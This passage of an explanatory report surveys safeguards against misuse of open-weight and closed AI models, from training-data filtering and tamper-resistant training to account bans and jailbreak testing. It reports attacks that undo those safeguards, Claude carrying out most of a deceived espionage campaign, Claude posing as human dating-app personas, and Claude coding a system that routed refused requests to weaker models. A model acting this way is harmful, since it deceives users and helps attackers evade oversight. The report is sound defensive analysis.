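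The researchers also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made another version in which the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

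The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The attack ran for 10,000 steps, with one weight update per step, and used about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted it, and held out more than ten times as long as models with the best existing protections added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, so this safeguard is much less likely to be lost by accident than refusals are.

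Filtering caused no measurable loss in four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could still have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were also weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the original biology questions. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and nobody has published a comparable test on a model of that size.

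The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily train for longer, and think that good data would be the main obstacle. The WMDP data and tests, which also cover chemistry and cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000 to make. The researchers suggest that a set of fine-tuning data could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help, and that truly hazardous data might be harder still to assemble. If that is right, filtering raises R far more than one would estimate from the computing cost alone. But nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

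### Supplying the missing knowledge

An attacker may not need to put the knowledge back into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. An attacker could therefore give the model the right papers or connect it to a search tool.

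O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the material gets little extra help from the model. This argument is less convincing if the person can find a paper but can't understand it. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, so a model that lacks the background may also be poor at research. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. The value of filtering depends heavily on whether this is true, because most people who want a model's help will be able to give it documents.

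Circuit breaking, a second protection, trains a finished model so that its internal activity changes in response to harmful text but stays the same for harmless text. Filtered models with this extra training resisted answering the biology questions even when the summary contained the answer. However, none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

On a closed platform, the same weakness could be useful. A company could offer everyone a filtered model but connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted users. The company would control the database, so other customers could not reach it through the service.

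O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. They had another AI model rewrite the scientific documents with errors and added the results to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

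### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best when the dangerous ability depends on precise facts found in a small, recognisable group of documents. Much of the biology that worries weapons experts is like this. A model can write a business letter or fix a spreadsheet without being trained on papers about how viruses spread between mammals.

Hacking is harder to separate from useful work. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand how software works, how it fails and what a repair looks like. Defenders and attackers both learn this from programming manuals, bug reports and published fixes. Removing all of that material would make the model a poor programmer, while removing only the guides to breaking into systems would leave most of the underlying skill. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and no one has published evidence that filtering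 can durably remove offensive skill while leaving defensive skill intact.

The data bottleneck is also weaker in hacking than in biology, because a computer can often check at once whether an attack on a test program worked. A model can therefore improve through practice without expert-written examples. Checking a biological method may take weeks in a laboratory. GLM-5.3's gains in attack-writing came from the later stage of training alone, so clean data in the first stage would not necessarily have prevented them.

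Filtering is also a poor way to make a model polite or get it to refuse harmful requests. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to insult someone or agree to a harmful request. It may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

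Filtering scientific material out of training data has also had mixed results. Casper and colleagues say that filtering whole fields of science seems to work better than filtering niche topics, and that the filtering on gpt-oss proved ineffective in OpenAI's worst-case tests. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't tell whether a failure came from the method or from how the developer applied it.

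### Training a finished model to resist tampering

A developer has to filter training data before training the model. If it discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model, filtering would mean training again from the start, at great expense. Two other methods can be applied to the finished model. Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge, and tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard hard to undo.

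Tamirisa and colleagues developed one of the best-known versions of tamper-resistant training, called TAR. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. The training program then simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for misuse, and measures how much dangerous ability the attacked version has. It adjusts the original weights so that the next attack should achieve less, and repeats the process with different attacks. Throughout, it also penalises any loss of ordinary ability. In simplified notation, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

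λ₁ × average of D(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × G(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, D penalizes the dangerous ability that remains in it, and G penalizes damage to the general ability of the model the developer will release. The average covers all the simulated attacks, and the two λ values set the weight of each penalty.

The choice of D matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried an earlier method, which makes the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error was huge for the first few steps of the attack but soon fell, and the attacker recovered. They had more success training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next fragment of text, an approach that held up throughout the simulated attack.

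"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" reported in 2024 that safeguards built with a method called TAR resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests with up to 26 attacks, while preserving the model's harmless abilities. The paper presented this as evidence that progress was possible on a problem some researchers considered hopeless.

Later tests were much less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR as a comparison, citing two studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 that TAR's developers had published. After the most effective attack that left its remaining general ability largely intact, it scored 0.76 on their harm scale, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary version. But before any attack, it scored only 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while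 the ordinary version scored about 45%. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences, including TAR, to three models with about 8 billion weights. On two of the models, four of the defences barely changed the average harm score after deliberate attacks. Two others cut the Llama models' general scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the attacked models still complied with most harmful requests. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

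Some of these methods may still help when fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident. In a separate test, a model released by the developers of a defence called CRL had an average harm score of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary model. That would benefit a company adapting a model for customer service, even though CRL did almost nothing against deliberate attacks.

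Tamper-resistant training may come too late if it starts after a model is finished, because knowledge from the first stage of training is hard to remove. Casper and colleagues suggest running it for much longer, or during the original training, but they think protections added afterwards may have fundamental limits.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. A developer that wanted a version with advanced virology for vaccine researchers and another without it for the public would have to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both from one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, a software company that did the research with Anthropic.

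A method called GRAM adds a small module to every layer of the model for each sensitive field. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the general weights learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Much of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module. After training, the developer can keep the module for approved users and delete it for everyone else.

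Roland and colleagues measure success by how well a model predicts text in each field. They compare it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means the model matches the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

The first model had only 26 million weights and was trained on children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which could be removed. It scored 0.95 on the removable topics that it retained, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. Switching off the module for stories about deadlines lowered its score on that topic to 0.61, close to the filtered model's 0.65.

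The next experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four specialist fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed ability in its field about as effectively as filtering did, with little effect on general performance. One training run gave 16 possible versions of the model, one for each combination of the four modules. A conventional unlearning method also seemed to work, but a little fine-tuning restored most of the ability it had suppressed.

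GRAM clearly outperformed filtering when half the training data had no labels. Filtering can't remove a virology paper that nobody has labelled, so the filtered models still learned a lot from such papers and scored 0.85 on the fields that filtering was meant to remove, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. A real developer would probably have imperfect labels, so this result may be more useful than GRAM's results with perfect ones.

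GRAM continued to match filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights, though the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once each. Larger models lost more of the removed ability relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues caution that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects. An attacker who can't get the ordinary model cares only about how capable the available one is.

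The attempts to restore the knowledge were also modest, using about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The amount stayed the same as the models grew, so the attack became smaller relative to the original training, which probably explains part of the improvement with size. Roland and colleagues expect that a much larger attack would recover some of the ability, as it would even from a model trained on filtered data.

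The sensitive cybersecurity data consisted of academic papers on the subject, while the general weights were trained on ordinary code. Removing the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but the researchers did not test whether it also made the model worse at finding flaws in software.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production version of Claude and is not sure it ever will. The researchers do not yet know how it interacts with the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

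If GRAM works in larger models, a developer could publish a version without the sensitive modules and offer the complete model only through a closed service. Vetted defenders could use the dangerous abilities through the service, while everyone else could download the rest of the model. This would require those abilities to be confined to the modules, which is doubtful for hacking, and the developer would have to keep the complete weights secure.

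### Encrypted and hardware-bound weights

Another approach is to give people a copy of the model that they cannot run without the developer's help. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish encrypted weights and keep to itself the ability to encrypt requests in a form the model can use. Users would have to send their requests to the developer for encryption, so it could refuse some of them.

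The method is far from practical for large language models. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times as large.

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips that check whether they are allowed to run it. Ordinary software already uses similar protections, but Casper and colleagues doubt that such protections would suit the many kinds of computers people run open models on. The special hardware might also be too expensive for smaller developers.

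A third option is to publish part of a model and keep the remaining layers on the developer's server. The user's computer and the server would have to exchange data for every fragment of text, which would slow the model down. An attacker might also reconstruct the missing layers, or train a replacement by studying what they do. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would need to hide to prevent this.

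These are forms of restricted access. Casper and colleagues note that they are not open-weight release in the usual sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently. They could be useful as stages before full release, but their protection ends when the developer publishes the ordinary weights. Until then, users would lack the independence from the supplier that makes open weights attractive.

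### What would show that a safeguard lasts

Developers choose which attacks to test before they release a defence, but an attacker can study the finished defence and look for something the developers missed. A defence can therefore pass its developers' tests and fail a wider set. Casper and colleagues write that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In tests by other researchers, the best defences last for only several hundred training steps. The difference in units also makes these results hard to compare, since 500 steps with 64 examples each would use 32,000 examples.

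Hossain and colleagues show how much a defence's apparent success can depend on the strength of the attack used to test it. They adjusted a defence called Booster to resist a short attack in which only a small share of the training data was harmful. On one model, it cut the harm score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But against a full-strength attack, no version of Booster kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models tested.

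Outside testers should also try to weaken safeguards by methods other than fine-tuning. Most research on tamper resistance has focused on fine-tuning, although people can weaken safeguards by merging models, compressing them or changing their internal activity as they run. Testing every method and setting would require too many resources, and Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet know which tests they could safely leave out.

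Filtering has not passed such a test either. Hossain and colleagues studied only defences based on refusal, although they could have used their system on filtered models. O'Brien and Casper, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, are also the first two names on *Open Technical Problems*, so that paper's favourable assessment of filtering is not independent confirmation.

A convincing test would give a full-sized model, already trained to follow instructions, to several outside teams that knew how the defence worked. The teams could combine fine-tuning with search tools and supplied documents, and their budget would be close to the cost of the attacker's best alternative. They would run the same attacks on an unprotected copy to check that any failed attack was due to the defence rather than their own lack of skill. Specialists would judge the results, probably in private, on tasks closer to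 real misuse than multiple-choice questions. The model would also have to remain useful for ordinary work.

The teams would report how much dangerous ability they recovered at each level of spending, including the value of their own time and data. The safeguard would pass if nobody reached the dangerous level for less than A. No published defence has produced such a result. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* come closest, but they are small, and they failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

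Even a successful test would apply only to one ability in one model at the time of testing. Both R and A will fall as methods improve and other developers release new models. A developer would therefore need to ensure that R was far enough above A at release that it would not fall below A while the ability was still dangerous.

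## How well enforcement works on closed platforms

Nobody has yet built a safeguard that reliably survives once a model's weights are public, so the safety case for closed platforms depends heavily on how well developers use the control they keep. Most of the evidence on this comes from the developers themselves. It includes successes, but also cases of banned users returning within days.

### The enforcement chain

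A company can first screen for misuse when someone opens an account, by checking payment details and location and sometimes asking for proof of identity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic can demand such proof from accounts that show signs of abuse or seem to operate from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans those that fail. These checks stop careless people but miss anyone who buys access through a reseller or uses somebody else's credentials. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

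Access tiers limit what each customer can use. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public, while only a small number of approved partners get Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. People without access to Mythos 5 can't manipulate it into producing harmful output. This protection depends on careful vetting, and an approved user can still misuse the model or lose control of an account.

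Anthropic also filters requests and answers with classifiers, smaller AI systems that stop an exchange when it looks dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the filter should then reach only harmless or ambiguous material, but the service also refuses more legitimate work.

Filters work poorly when no single exchange looks harmful. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play invented people in more than 20 dating apps, which told customers that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

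Investigators can detect such a scheme by monitoring across accounts for shared payment methods, similar prompts and simultaneous traffic, but they need records to do this. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, a policy that its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as damaging to its relations with customers. A company can also monitor only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so each developer may see only part of it.

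When investigators find misuse, the company can ban the accounts and refer the case to the authorities or to other developers. A banned user can open a new account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier disruption. A referral can do more, because police can pursue the person and another developer can look for them on its own service.

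The company can also repair the system by training the model further or retraining the classifiers that act as its filters. Many of the repairs Anthropic describes are to its classifiers, which are probably quicker to retrain than the main model because they are smaller. A repair fixes only a known weakness, and it may make the service refuse harmless requests more often. It also does little good if the company still sells an older model with weaker protections.

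The developer's last step is to withdraw the model, which ends all use of it on the service, lawful or not. Withdrawal doesn't remove answers people have already saved or affect similar models from other developers.

### An espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), called the group behind it GTG-1002. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

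The group tried to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that some attempts succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts. It also warned the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and added new classifiers, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

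If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no developer could have noticed the campaign or warned the victims. But the warning came after some of the break-ins, and the bans did not stop other attackers from working the same way. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, use this style of attack. One suspected Russian espionage group had used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

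### Research that could support biological weapons

The same September report contains five cases of biological research that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic believes no other private company had published such evidence from its own platform. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

In the first case, Anthropic's filter blocked requests in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute to make chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators traced the requests to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator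 was back within days. He then changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. Claude also later helped edit material from the chikungunya research.

Another researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models. Anthropic judges that these gave limited, mostly clerical help. The safeguards reduced the help the researcher received but did not stop the misuse.

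In the remaining cases, the filters let most of the work through. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins with possible medical uses. Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and new research of this kind was outside that purpose.

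The headline of The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) suggests a clearer success than Anthropic's account supports. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher when both ask the same technical question. It now thinks only approved users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times much the same. Approval would have to cover the institution as well as the person, and resellers would have to be kept from getting approved accounts.

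### An influence operation in Latin America

OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026 that it had banned accounts belonging to a Russian influence operation that aimed mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report about one such event prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

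The operators also ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI gave the operation the second-highest rating on an impact scale, higher than any other operation it had disrupted. OpenAI could not confirm everything the operators claimed, and found that they had looked for events to take credit for.

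The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and those reports helped expose them. Only a minority of the work involved making fake material with AI. The ban therefore took away a useful office tool, but they could probably still run another fake research centre. OpenAI may have helped more by passing information to the authorities, which Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* mentions only briefly.

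### Why most documented misuse involves closed models

OpenAI could read the Russians' reports because the Russians wrote them on OpenAI's service. If they had used an open model on their own computers, the operation could have had the same effect in Peru and Poland, and OpenAI would have had nothing to publish. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted that attackers would run their models locally the following year and that outsiders would no longer see such operations.

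Some misusers already use a closed platform alongside a model they run elsewhere. Anthropic's September report describes a China-based defence researcher who used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets while running another model on an internal network. Anthropic could investigate what he did with Claude, but not what he did with the other model.

Closed models account for most documented misuse partly because their developers monitor their use. Counting published cases is therefore a poor way to compare closed and open models. The shortage of documented cases involving open models doesn't show how much criminals use them.

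The record of closed models has gaps too. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies the methods of attackers who used Claude, based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It therefore leaves out anyone who escaped detection. If skilled attackers are better at hiding, the study will make attackers as a group look less skilled than they are.

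Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are notable and new, not typical. Outsiders can't check most of the details, and The National (2026) quotes a social media user who accused Anthropic of making claims "that cannot be verified". Some secrecy is reasonable because full details could expose innocent people or help future attackers. But an independent auditor could examine the records without publishing them.

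### Jailbreaks, hosted fine-tuning and stolen weights

A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks unlock only one kind of answer, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range, so whoever finds one can reuse it or share it with people who couldn't have found it themselves. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June 2026, though researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass within days of the launch.

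Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to make serious jailbreaks hard to develop and to detect them quickly. Until it detects one, attackers who know the method can keep using it.

Fine-tuning services create another weakness, because a customer can use them to undo a model's refusals without receiving its weights. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this could be done to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Platforms can reduce this risk by screening the training data and retesting the altered model, and filters around the model can still catch some of what it no longer refuses.

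If someone steals the weights, the entire chain fails, as it does when a developer publishes them. Theft may even be worse than open release in one respect, because if the thief keeps the copy secret, defenders get no access to the model and may not know that the thief has it. A stolen access key is much less serious because the company can cancel it.

### Distillation through fake accounts

A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability by training on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Resellers supplied much of this access. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax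 moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic improved its detection, tightened checks on the kinds of account that people most often faked, and shared what it knew with other companies. In September it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including the three it had already named. These are its counts of exchanges where it gave a total:

| Developer | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
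|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The table suggests that the first round of bans failed to deter DeepSeek and Moonshot. Bans in the later campaigns also had limited effect. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to another pool. The table doesn't show how fast distillation grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting it.

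All these figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Moonshot denied a similar charge from American officials in July. Fortune (2026) also reported a dispute over what counts as standard practice, since developers routinely distil their own models. Using fake accounts and stolen payment cards is harder to defend as standard practice.

One episode suggests that strong safeguards can protect a particular model. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract hacking ability from Fable 5 but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then used another American developer's best model instead, with Claude Opus 4.6 mainly grading the answers, because its staff thought both had weaker protections. If that account is right, closed services may have helped to build the open-weight model whose hacking ability Anthropic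 later criticised.

Filters against dangerous requests cannot fully stop distillation from passing on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can improve a model's biological or hacking ability even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. Distillation does not copy the original model's safeguards. A closed platform can therefore shorten the capability lag even if its weights never leak.

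### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a government order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

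CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check people's nationality as they used the service, so it cut off everyone. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Fable 5 was unavailable within hours. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

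The letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic later explained that the order came after the Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 had identified software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

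If those tests were sound, the suspension prevented very little misuse, because people could get the same help elsewhere. But most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in having the suspension lifted.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies only to that method. The classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

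The repair and the withdrawal both worked, and neither would have been possible with published weights. The withdrawal also cut off every lawful user, including the approved partners who used Mythos 5 to defend computer networks. Better identity checks would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, though it would have had to collect proof of nationality from all its customers. Lawful foreign users would still have lost access.

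Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called this the first known American use of this kind of export control. Some observers suspected a political motive. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This request suggests that Anthropic was not the only target.

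Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence. Such a process would matter more for closed models than for open ones, because whoever can order a closed model withdrawn has power over everyone who depends on it.

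### Measuring the harm that enforcement prevents

Developers usually report how many accounts or operations they have stopped. OpenAI, for example, reported stopping more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. These counts don't measure how much harm the bans prevented.

Suppose 100 groups would each cause 10 units of harm in a year if nobody interfered. A company bans 60 of them, on average after they have done half their harm, and half of the banned groups carry on just as effectively with another account or model. Enforcement prevents 60 × 5 × 0.5 = 150 units, or 15% of the total. If the company had banned the same 60 groups after only a tenth of the harm, and only a fifth had carried on, it would have prevented 60 × 9 × 0.8 = 432 units, or about 43%. The company would report 60 disruptions in both cases. Neither result includes the harm avoided because some groups expected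 to get caught and never tried.

Outside testers could estimate the share of misuse that a company detects by opening accounts and imitating known forms of misuse with harmless substitutes, without warning the monitoring staff. They would record how many of these accounts the company caught and how long each took to catch.

The company could also borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. If automated systems find *a* misusers, investigators working separately find *b*, and *m* people appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

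N ≈ (a × b) / m

If one list has 500 people, the other has 200 and 100 are on both, the estimate is 1,000 misusers. The company would have found 600 different people and missed about 400. Investigators often follow up automated alerts, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any people who can evade both methods.

Developers would have to cooperate to measure what banned users do next, since many switch to a competitor. Researchers could also give volunteers a harmless task that resembles an attack, with some using a guarded closed model and others using the best open model available. If both groups did equally well, the closed model's filters would be preventing little harm of that kind.

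Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the bypass that led to the June order would score low on the first measure. The scale would help developers decide which weaknesses to repair first, but they would still need to count how often people used each one.

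Comparisons between models also have to account for how long each was available and to whom. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models in cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing such misuse. But the public could use Fable 5 for just over two of those nine months, and Mythos was never open to the public. A fairer measure would be confirmed cases per million users or requests, alongside the share of legitimate requests that the filters refused.

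## Autonomous vulnerability discovery and the spread of cyber capability

Outside testers have measured hacking more thoroughly than any other dangerous AI capability. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested closed and open-weight models on the same exercises, so they can estimate how many months the open models are behind. Keeping a model closed gives defenders roughly that much time, and the benefit depends on how many flaws they can fix in it.

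### Finding a flaw, proving it and carrying out an attack

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone use it in ways its developers never intended, such as to read another user's files. To find one, a person or a model studies the code or tests the program until something looks wrong. Many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless, so the next step is to build an exploit, a working demonstration of what an attacker could do with the flaw. In the worst case, the attacker could run any code on the machine.

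A complete attack takes much more than an exploit. The attacker has to get into a network, move between machines, gain permissions and reach the target before defenders remove them. A model that does this alone has to keep to a plan over hundreds or thousands of actions.

Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. They also need to prove it exists, because a large software project can receive more bug reports than its staff have time to investigate, and a working exploit helps them decide what to fix first. Some companies also hire people to attack their networks, but most software makers never need that. Allowing bug-hunting while blocking attacks would therefore meet their needs, but it is difficult because an exploit written for a bug report can work just as well in an attack.

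Testers measure these abilities separately. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, along with the fix for each. The model builds the most powerful exploit it can, and its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches across all the flaws. A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. "The Last Ones", built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

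### The closed frontier

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It initially completed 3 of 10 runs, and 6 of 10 in later testing. In September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety policy.

The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers left open on purpose. AISI therefore built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no route deliberately left open.

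Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the exercise, in which the models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research network. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not interrupted by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run.

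The result has several qualifications. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. Some standard Windows protections were also off because they did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had none of the cloud services most organisations use. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the runs are better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of how well they can get in.

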